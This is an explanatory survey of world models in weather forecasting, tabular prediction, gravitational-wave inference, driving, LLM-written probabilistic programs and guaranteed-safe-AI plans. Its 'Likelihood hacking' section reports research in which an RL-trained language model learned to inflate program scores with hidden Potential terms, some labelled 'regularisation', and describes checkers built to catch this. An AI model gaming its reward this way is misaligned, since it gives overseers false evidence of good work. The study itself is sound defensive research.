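Google DeepMind's GenCast replaced the simulation and kept the data assimilation. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, split the problem into two factors:

P(present and future states | observations) = P(present state | observations) × P(future states | present state)

GenCast's network was trained only for the last factor, on 40 years of past analyses. GenCast starts from random noise and uses the two most recent weather states to refine it, in 20 steps, into a map of the weather 12 hours ahead. It then adds that map to its inputs to predict the next 12 hours, and 30 such rounds make a 15-day forecast. GenCast makes an ensemble by running the forecast repeatedly with different noise. Each forecast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

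The main measure of success was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − another member|

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 20 or 24 degrees, with equal probability. A large ensemble with half its members at each value scores 1 in either case, while a single forecast of the average, 22, scores 2.

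On data from 2019, GenCast did significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. For forecasts of one to four days, its average cyclone tracks were about as accurate as ECMWF's at lead times 12 hours shorter. The combinations overlap a great deal, so they amount to far fewer than 1,320 separate tests. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of the main results because they did not trust the data, and they scored each system against analyses of the kind it started from. But the baseline was the world's best operational ensemble, unlike the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found in research on fluid flow.

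*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test, using weather stations that Google's latest neural network had not seen in training. The network's CRPS for temperature at short lead times was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. By then the main competition was between neural networks. Over six weeks in summer 2026, WeatherNext 3 beat ECMWF's learned ensemble by about 10% on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast.

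Those figures come from Google, so ECMWF's decision to adopt a neural network is stronger evidence. ECMWF has run the single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally since 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version since 1 July 2025. It upgraded both in May 2026. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the single-forecast version outperformed the physics-based system for the vast majority of variables and lead times. According to ECMWF, the ensemble version is more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF still runs and develops the physics-based system alongside AIFS.

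Users of a learned weather forecast can't follow the calculation behind it, but they can notice when its maps of temperature, wind and pressure look wrong. Rasp and colleagues found that individual rainfall maps contained hexagonal patterns that follow the network's internal grid, and that temperatures jumped suddenly every six hours. They explain that the network is scored on each place and time separately during training, so it can do well even when neighbouring values don't fit together.

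### Record-breaking heat

Evidence conflicted on whether networks trained on past weather would fail on weather more extreme than anything in the record. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found physics-based models better at predicting record heat, cold and wind, while Olivetti and Messori found networks marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

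Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, attribute much of the apparent weakness to the kind of forecast that researchers tested. Most studies used networks that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise its squared error. This training leads a network to predict 22 degrees in the example above, and so to understate extremes. The physics-based forecast used for comparison was a single simulation, which can overshoot as well as fall short.

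Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, over all land areas in 2022:

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, with a standard statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The ranges cover different lead times, and the last column is for forecasts three days ahead. The correction made the physics-based ensemble miss fewer records but predict too many. WeatherNext 2, the network before WeatherNext 3, predicted about the right number. The study covers one year and only heat, so Zhang and colleagues may still be right about cold and wind.

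### Forecasts still start from physics

In September 2026, ECMWF's *Annual Seminar 2026* stated that data assimilation "continues to underpin all operational weather forecasting", including forecasts made by neural networks. AIFS starts from ECMWF's analysis. WeatherNext 3 also uses raw satellite images, which let it produce a new forecast every hour, but it still needs two physics-based analyses as input. Much of its training data also consists of past analyses, so a physics-based model had already processed much of the atmospheric data it learned from.

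This dependence has caused at least one visible failure. After AIFS went into service, it began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". One cause was an update to the physics-based system that changed the soil moisture values in the analysis, making them unlike those the network had learned from. In plans presented to users, ECMWF (2026) expects that updates to the physics-based system will very probably require updating AIFS too.

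Researchers are also trying to forecast without the analysis. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) describes an ECMWF network that learns and forecasts from observations alone. The paper compares it with the physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The network's temperature forecasts near the ground started with an error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model, and remained more accurate until day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the physics-based model became more accurate after about a day. ECMWF had a prototype running in real time by November 2026.

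Microsoft's *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that observation-only systems still lag well behind operational physics-based ones, and proposes a regional system that uses no physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a less drastic option, which keeps the Bayesian structure of data assimilation but uses a generative network as the prior over plausible states. Data assimilation may therefore move to a neural network, as the simulation has, though no global service had made that change by late 2026.

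### Tables: a network trained on invented causes

Much business and scientific data comes in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each measurement. The usual task is to predict one column from the others. For years the strongest methods were collections of decision trees, trained from scratch on each new table. The neural network that eventually succeeded at this task, TabPFN from the company Prior Labs, learned from explicit causal models.

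A program first invents the models and uses them to generate tables:

```
diagram = sample(random diagram of causes and effects)
rule = sample(a random function for each variable)
for each row:
    for each variable, causes before effects:
        value = rule(values of its causes) + noise
table = sample(some of the variables)
```

*TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of these synthetic tables at about 130 million. The network receives each table with some entries in one column hidden, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts the hidden entries well. A user can then give it a real table, and it fills in the missing entries in a single pass without further training.

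This is amortised inference over whole models. The ideal prediction averages over every causal model that could have produced the table:

p(answer | new row, table) = Σ p(answer | new row, model) × p(model | table)

The two versions of the alarm program give a fault probability of 0.77 without the power glitch and 0.27 with it. If the glitch version is four times as probable as the other given the table, the right prediction is 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.37. A network trained in this way would output something close to 0.37, but its output would not show that a power glitch was the likely explanation, or that the prediction combined two explanations.

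The method has scaled quickly. Prior Labs intended TabPFN-2.5 for tables of up to 50,000 rows, and Grinsztajn, Sidhoum and colleagues (2026) extended the limit to a million in *TabPFN-3*. *TabPFN-3* reports that a single pass of the new network beat every other model, including combinations of models tuned for the task, on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables. These are the developers' own results. Prior Labs also released a version of TabPFN-2.5 with extra training on real tables, but TabPFN-3 learned only from synthetic ones. Other researchers have trained networks of the same type to find clusters in data and to estimate the effects of treatments.

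Anyone with access to the generating program can read its assumptions about how causes produce effects. But *TabStruct* (2025) points out that the synthetic tables have no real-world meaning, so a doctor who read the program would learn what kinds of relationships the network was trained on and nothing about patients. The trained network is harder to read than the program, and *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) had to investigate whether it encodes causal knowledge at all.

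### Gravitational waves: a network that the model can check

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as minute changes in length. Physicists have an explicit model of the recording:

data = waveform(masses, distance, position in the sky, ...) + detector noise

Inferring the source masses from gravitational-wave data used to take about a day of sampling for each event. DINGO, a neural network that performs amortised inference, reduced that to 20 seconds. *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021) reports very close agreement with the standard programs on eight real events. A later version, for a planned European detector, had more than 300 million weights and was trained on five million simulated waveforms.

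A fast answer is of limited use if nobody can tell when it is wrong. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) therefore uses the explicit model to check the network. DINGO proposes many possible sets of masses and other causes, and the computer gives each an importance weight w, the same correction that rescued the badly trained alarm network. If the network has found the exact posterior, all the weights are equal. The usual measure is the sampling efficiency:

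efficiency = (Σ w)² / (n × Σ w²)

where n is the number of proposals. The alarm network has an efficiency of 82%. After weighting, 1,000 of its guesses are worth about 820 from the true posterior. At an efficiency of 1% they would be worth only ten, a clear warning that the network had done badly on that event. The user can then draw more proposals or go back to a standard sampler.

Efficiency can be high even when the samples miss part of the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks and the network has learned one of them perfectly but never proposes the other. All the weights are equal, so the efficiency is 100%, although the samples leave out half the posterior. *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) warns that such a gap would also bias the estimated marginal likelihood. In this example, the estimate would be half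 the true value.

DINGO's training makes such gaps less likely. Its loss becomes very large if the network gives a true cause a probability density close to zero, so the network tends to spread its guesses too widely rather than leave something out. This tendency does not guarantee full coverage. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies the method to problems with 21 unknowns, states full coverage as a condition for its results.

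The weights also test the network only against the physicists' model. If a burst of interference in a detector is unlike the noise in the model, the corrected network will give the same wrong answer as MCMC. The correction is still a big improvement on amortised inference without a check, but it only works for simulators whose likelihood can be calculated.

### Driving

Engineers traditionally divide a self-driving system into modules. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path. The perception module has long been a neural network, so a modular system isn't an explicit generative model from end to end. But the lists passed between modules have defined meanings, so after a crash with a pedestrian, an engineer can see whether perception missed the person or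 planning failed to brake.

Such lists can also lose information. Suppose the perception system gives an object on the road a 95% chance of being a plastic bag and a 5% chance of being something solid. If it passes on only the more likely label, the planning system has no information that would make it slow the car. End-to-end training avoids this by adjusting every part of the network to improve the final driving decision, much as it did for speech recognisers.

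Wayve, a British company, has trained networks to drive end to end since it started in 2017. Tesla adopted this approach in early 2024 with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which replaced most of its hand-written driving rules. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began with separate modules and later trained larger networks that each do the work of several modules. Engineers can combine the two designs by training a whole chain of networks for the final decision and still having it output a readable list of objects along the way.

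Waymo has published the most detailed safety data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (an 82% reduction), and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (a 95% reduction). These figures imply about three of the more serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but even twice as many would be a reduction of about 90%.

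This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads they use. It is very weak evidence about modular and end-to-end designs, because it compares the cars with people, not other software. Waymo and Tesla also differ in more than software design. Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. About nine-tenths of the miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, where it rarely snows. Tesla's customers drive almost anywhere, and most miles driven with its software have had a person at the wheel who could take over before a crash.

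A lower crash rate for either company could therefore come from its sensors, its maps, its choice of roads or its human supervisors. To isolate the effect of the software design, someone would have to test both designs in the same cars, with the same sensors and maps, on the same streets. No company appears to have published such a test.

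## Language models that write probabilistic programs, 2023 to 2026

Until about 2023, people had to write explicit models by hand, and a good one could take experts years. Large language models can now draft a plausible probabilistic program in minutes. This removes much of the work, but someone still has to check whether the program is correct.

### Draft, infer, score and revise

Most of these systems work in a loop. A language model reads a description of the problem and some data, then drafts a program. An inference engine runs the program on the data, and a score measures how well the program fits. The language model receives the score, often with examples of the worst errors, and writes another draft.

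The score is usually the marginal likelihood or the error on held-out data. Suppose the loop has a log of 10,000 checks from the machine with two alarms, and it starts from the four-line program that leaves out the shared power supply. If the next draft adds the line for power glitches, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood rises by about 125 nats. The odds in favour of the new draft are then about 10^54 to 1, so the loop keeps the line. With only 100 checks, the odds would be about 3.5 to 1.

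*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, used the language model mainly to translate ordinary English into a probabilistic program. Background knowledge becomes the generative model, reported facts become observations, and the question becomes a query that the inference engine answers. The language model supplies knowledge of the world, and the engine computes the probabilities, which language models do less reliably.

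### World models in ordinary code

Other researchers wanted programs that predict the results of an agent's actions. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model edits a simulator, and a search procedure selects the versions that best explain recorded moves. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that such repeated rewriting and testing can take a lot of computation.

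WorldCoder, from the same period, writes one Python function to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. It plans with these functions, and the language model revises them when a prediction fails or the planner can't find a way to the goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with asking a language model to simulate the world directly, which requires a new call for every step. WorldCoder's finished program runs without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can also inspect and replay the program. But WorldCoder assumes that nothing happens by chance, and it searches for one large program that explains everything, which becomes difficult outside simple grid and text games.

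Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, called experts. One might cover what happens when the player touches a skull, and another how fast the player moves left on a platform. The system multiplies their predictions together:

P(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × ...

The weights θ reflect how well each expert explains the recorded play. Suppose the player presses left beside a wall. An expert on movement, with weight 1, assigns a probability of 0.9 to moving and 0.1 to staying put. An expert on walls, with weight 2, assigns 0.1 to moving and 0.9 to staying put. The weighted products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for staying put, which normalize to a 0.1 probability of moving. The system deletes experts whose weights fall too low.

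The language model writes each expert as plain Python without randomness, and the system adds the uncertainty afterwards. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found this much more effective than asking the model to write probabilistic programs directly, presumably because language models have seen far more ordinary Python than probabilistic code.

The PoE-World paper tests its system on two Atari games. In one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past hazards to reach a key, so a learning system can play for a very long time without scoring. For each game, PoE-World received a demonstration of less than a minute, then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. The paper also tests it on altered versions, which rearranged familiar objects and came with no new demonstration.

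| System | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

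PPO is a standard method that trains a neural network to choose actions without a world model. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World still lost badly, while PPO won comfortably once it had enough practice. But only PoE-World reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge. PoE-World's simulation also helped with training. A network that first practised in it needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without that practice.

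None of the systems in the table uses a neural world model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite the faults of one such model, Diamond, which even after training on almost 100 hours of play could predict that a player would walk through a wall. PoE-World had an easier task in one respect, because separate software turned each frame into a list of objects for it. The researchers had to repair that software by hand for each game. *Code World Model* (2026) describes how a coding agent can maintain the rules of a visual world in code while a learned video model draws it.

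### Two simulated businesses

*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes OneLife, which also learns weighted laws in code, but from a single episode of exploration, without a demonstration, in a partly random world. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues argue that both OneLife and PoE-World can represent only fairly simple randomness. Their system, CASSANDRA, is meant for businesses, where an action such as buying a better oven has a fixed cost and an uncertain effect on sales.

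CASSANDRA handles the two kinds of effect separately. For the fixed rules, a language model writes short Python functions from the documentation. When one of them makes a wrong prediction, the language model proposes changes to single functions, and the system accepts a change only if it also improves predictions on other recorded events. For the uncertain quantities, the language model proposes a Bayesian network, and a search adjusts its arrows to maximise

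average log-likelihood − λ₁ × arrows / variables² + λ₂ × log P("yes")

The middle term discourages unnecessary arrows. P("yes") is the probability that the language model outputs "yes" when asked whether the arrows are consistent with the documentation. Small neural networks then learn how strongly each quantity depends on its causes. A manager could therefore see which quantities affect which, but not easily how large each effect is, because that is encoded in the networks' trained weights.

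The harder test was a simulated theme park in which the planner builds rides, runs shops and hires staff. CASSANDRA learned from 84 recorded games played by a planner with access to the real simulator. Lymperopoulos and colleagues then ran each system 36 times on park layouts it had not seen. The comparison system, WALL-E, uses a language model to predict the next state directly.

| World model used by the planner | Parks solvent after 50 days | Error on uncertain quantities | Seconds per prediction |
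|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-E | 27% ± 14% | 0.515 | 222 |
| CASSANDRA with no arrows between uncertain quantities | 29% ± 14% | 0.254 | 8 |
| CASSANDRA with arrows in a random chain | 47% ± 16% | 0.249 | 10 |
| CASSANDRA | 95% ± 5% | 0.248 | 11 |

CASSANDRA outperformed WALL-E partly because its world model was faster, which let its planner consider more possible futures in the hour or so each planner had to choose an action. WALL-E was more accurate on numbers that follow fixed rules, with an error of 0.084 against CASSANDRA's 0.176. Both systems used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was well behind the best by 2026. The experiment did not include a purely neural world model trained on the same games.

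The last three rows are more worrying for anyone who relies on automatic scores, because these versions had nearly the same prediction error but very different survival rates. Without arrows between the uncertain quantities, a simulation can combine values that would never occur together, such as a filthy park and a large crowd of satisfied guests. This hardly affects the average error, which is calculated for each quantity separately.

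A simpler simulation of a coffee shop gave the same result. The full model earned about twice as much as the version without arrows, although their prediction errors were statistically indistinguishable. Its readable diagram also helps people learn from the model and correct it. The search had found that customer satisfaction raises the number of customers on the same day, which the documentation did not mention. It had also drawn a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, which a café owner would notice at once.

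WorldCoder, PoE-World, OneLife and CASSANDRA all appear to be research systems, with no known deployment.

### Likelihood hacking

The systems above use scores to choose among drafts. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself to write programs with high scores. They found that the model learned to write programs with false scores.

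A short program for three coin flips shows how this can happen:

```
p = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
observe(flips, Bernoulli(p))
add_to_score(5)
```

The first two lines are a valid model of a coin with an unknown bias. They give the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/12. The third line adds 5 to the logarithm of the score, which multiplies the apparent likelihood by e^5, or about 148. The sequence now seems to have a probability of 12.4, although no probability can exceed 1.

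The third line does not improve the model. The factor of 148 cancels out in Bayes' rule, so the posterior for the coin's bias is unchanged, and someone who checked only the posterior would find nothing wrong. Testing on new flips would not reveal the problem either, since the line raises the score whatever the data are.

Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking by adding up the program's scores for every possible data set:

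Σ Z(y) ≠ 1

Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that the program reports for data y. Three flips have eight possible results, whose probabilities should add up to 1, but with the third line they add up to 148. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

In the experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote PyMC programs for sets of three yes-or-no values. Its reward was the log marginal likelihood. The two training runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step, and programs that failed the sum test appeared by step 5 in both. Across the runs, 106 of 34,564 valid programs had log scores above zero, which is impossible on such data for a program whose probabilities sum to one, and 17 of those reached the researchers' limit of 20.

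Most of the hacks used `Potential`, a PyMC command that adds any chosen amount to the score. It has legitimate statistical uses, such as expressing an unusual prior. The prompt had listed it as an allowed command, so the language model did not have to discover it. Some programs labelled the added term "regularisation", which makes it look like ordinary statistical practice. Another program calculated its prediction for each flip from the flip itself. In the extreme case, such a program gives each of the eight results a probability near 1, so the probabilities add up to nearly 8.

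Hacking was still rare when the runs ended. `Potential` appeared in 4.6% of valid programs in one run and 3.6% in the other, while fewer than 1% of programs from seven language models without this training contained any exploit. The runs were short, though, and reinforcement learning tends to make behavior that earns high rewards more common.

### SafeStan and its limits

The remedy is to restrict the language. A program must observe each data point exactly once and can use it elsewhere only afterward. It can't add arbitrary amounts to the score or add two probability densities together without averaging them. Karwowski and colleagues proved that every program obeying these rules has probabilities that sum to one. This holds because the total probability splits into a chain of factors, one for each data point, and each factor sums to one. Raising the expected score then reduces the KL divergence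 between the program and the process that produced the data, as it should.

They built two checkers on this basis. SafePyMC looks for forbidden constructs in PyMC models, and it rejected all 20 hacked programs in a test set while accepting one honest program. It can't catch every hack, because Python lets a program alter almost anything as it runs. SafeStan applies stricter rules to Stan, whose syntax is more limited. In a 12-step training run with SafeStan, the system penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `Potential`. The run shows that developers can use such a checker during training, but it was too short to show that hacking stays rare in longer training.

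The rules also exclude legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models the researchers collected, 62% worked in SafeStan with minor changes or none. They estimate that supporting mixtures and replacing improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, with proper ones would raise this to 79.5%. Numerical errors could still produce a false score, as could flaws in approximate inference when models are too complex for exact calculation.

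The rules also don't ensure that a program describes the world accurately. The original alarm program leaves out the power supply, but it would pass every check because its probabilities sum to one. This limits how much SafeStan could contribute to a safety plan in which AI systems write the world model.

### Probabilistic programs as training data

Language models can also learn from probabilistic programs and then work without them. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent 14,912 situations in sport, healthcare and everyday life. In a typical one, the question is how strong a player is, given a few match results. The language model wrote a Pyro program for each situation, and an inference engine calculated the posterior for each question.

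These posteriors became the training targets for two small language models. If a program gave a probability of 0.3 to a strength of 36 out of 100, the language model was trained to answer "36" with probability 0.3. For one of the models, Llama 3, the R² with human judgements on new sports questions rose from 0.51 to 0.78. An earlier system that wrote and ran a program for every question had scored 0.77.

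Some of the benefits carried over to other tasks. On a test of estimating real-world quantities, Llama 3's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On a general knowledge test, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.281 to 0.112, although rescaling the original network's confidence alone reduced the gap to 0.100. Using both methods reduced it to 0.069. The network's accuracy on that test rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%.

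As with TabPFN, the finished system contains no explicit model. A user can ask how strong a player is and get a sensible distribution, but cannot inspect a program or change its assumptions. Errors in the programs also carry over into the network. Zhang and colleagues compared some of their programs with published ones and with human answers, but say stronger checks are needed.

### Forecasting hospital admissions

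The best evidence of AI-written models in live use comes from epidemic forecasting. Expert teams send weekly forecasts of US hospital admissions to shared hubs, and the CDC uses an ensemble of their submissions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that writes forecasting programs to compete with these teams.

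ERA repeatedly picks an existing program, has a language model rewrite it, and scores the result. It picks the program u with the highest value of

rank(u) + c × (1 / number of programs) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to u)

The first term favours programs with good scores, and the second favours those that ERA has rarely tried to improve, so ERA can return to an older idea when the current one stops improving.

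On COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, ERA had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the CDC ensemble. Like the CRPS used in weather forecasting, the score reflects how well a forecast expresses uncertainty. Hospitals often correct their figures weeks later. ERA made its forecasts after the season and used the corrected figures, while the expert teams had worked from the first, unreliable ones. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that this difference explained virtually all of ERA's lead. The two did equally well where the latest figure had changed by no more than 1%, but ERA's error score was 31% lower where it had changed by more than a quarter.

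Google then entered a revised system in the live competition. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that its ensemble matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) throughout the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk confirm that it ranked first for all three. CDC's *Consolidated Flu Forecasts Incident Hospitalization 2026 01 24* (2026) lists Google's entry beside one built with PyRenew, and the edition for 30 May 2026 still includes both. Inclusion in these editions is use by a public agency, though it does not show that any official acted on Google's forecasts.

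ERA's programs are readable code, but they aren't necessarily explicit generative models. Many of the best ones in the first study combined historical averages with recent trends, and some added a model of how infections spread. Such a program may forecast admissions very well without modeling why people fall ill. Martinson and colleagues changed the scoring scale to prevent reward hacking and used an automated judge to check that each program still followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

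Asking a language model to forecast the numbers directly is less promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no established evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. Like ERA, *NeoResearch* (2026) uses a language model to design small forecasting models that then run on their own.

### From writing to checking

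PoE-World's programs ran to more than 4,000 lines, and language models can now write much longer ones, so writing a long world model is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

A world model is harder to check than a rewrite of ordinary software. Engineers can check a rewrite by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, but a world model has to match the world, including quantities that nobody has recorded.

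The alarm program shows that a wrong program may score almost as well as the correct one. Adding the line for power glitches improved the fit by 125 nats only because the fault rate was fixed at 1%. If the original program has to learn the rate, its best fit to the same 10,000 checks is less than 1 nat worse than the correct program's, although its answers are even further from the truth. A language model might well suggest a shared power supply, since engineers have written a great deal about such faults. But the suggestion would barely improve the fit to the log, so the loop would have almost no basis for keeping it, and someone would have to check the wiring.

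Reading the code also takes time. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 20 hours to read 4,000 lines and about a year of full-time work to read 400,000. In a system like PoE-World, the reader also has to understand how hundreds of weighted experts combine, and a new round of revisions can make some of that analysis out of date. Language models can do much of the reading, and Karwowski and colleagues tested one as a judge of suspicious programs. The assurance then depends partly on a neural network, whose reasoning people can't inspect the way they can inspect a program's code.

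## Safety plans that need explicit world models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who want to check powerful AI systems against a world model have to decide who will write the model and how much of it people need to read. Some have changed their plans since 2024, partly because general-purpose AI improved faster than they expected.

Some of the groundwork dates from 2022, when Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues published 15 principles for proving that systems containing neural networks are safe. They pointed out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grouped this and several similar agendas under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

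### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, in a form that others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

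Suppose an AI system runs the machine with two alarms, and the specification forbids running it when the probability of a fault is above 30%. Both alarms ring, and the AI system proposes to keep running the machine. With the original four-line program as the world model, the verifier calculates a fault probability of 77% and blocks the action. With the power glitch included, it calculates 27% and allows the action. The verifier's arithmetic is correct both times, and the decisions differ only because the world models differ. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to check its outputs.

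Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee for a thousand-step plan is only 37%. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% would require an error rate of one in a million per step.

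The paper ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if researchers managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by people |
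| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

GenCast, the neural network that simulates the weather, would be at Level 1. NET-VISA comes close to Level 3, since people can examine its assumptions one by one. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on outside events, such as whether a program gives the right answer for every input. Even then, a proof can leave something out, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A single AI system can use different levels for different parts, such as strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

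### Who writes the model, and how it treats people

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that writing them by hand will work for an AI system that deals directly with the world economy or with human users. They suggest, among other options, having language models write probabilistic programs, as several research systems have since done. The resulting world model would be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it. The paper lists predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

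Some proponents of these safety plans acknowledge that readability and accuracy may conflict when the world model has to cover human behavior. A model that predicted people very accurately would itself be a general artificial intelligence, and probably no one could read it. The proponents suggest making the model nondeterministic, so that it lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities.

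Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. A learned model might give a 0.1% chance that the pedestrian will step into the road, with no reason that a person could follow. A nondeterministic model allows both possibilities, waiting and stepping out, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the car is safe in both cases. Anyone can read that model and agree with it, but it makes the AI system less useful because the car has to slow down for every pedestrian.

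Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them. One reason they give is that much of the cost is a one-off. Once people have agreed on specifications and built the verification tools, checking each new AI system should be fairly cheap, whereas thorough testing has to start again every time.

### ARIA changes course

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that has been running since mid-2024. The present director, Ammann, summarises the original plan in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. One set of teams would build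 the modelling and verification tools, another would train specialised AI to use them, and a third would apply the results.

ARIA cancelled the specialised training in 2025, shortly before applications for its second phase closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives the reasons. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably not have selected any of the applicants, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the teams were supposed to develop. This reasoning is close to Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, but it concerns specialised machine learning rather than hand-built knowledge.

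ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this work to tools that will let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and prove things about them. Ammann also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient to advanced AI, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The new plan still needs explicit models, and more kinds of them than before. Ammann wants a common mathematical language in which people and AI agents can combine differential equations, probabilistic models, electronic circuits and neural networks. It would represent ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which can't be reduced to a single probability. AI agents might produce proofs far larger than any that exist today, but a small trusted program can check them. People would concentrate on the specifications and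 assumptions, because a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if its assumptions are wrong.

Work on applications begins with cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would help protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed to write proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, and Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

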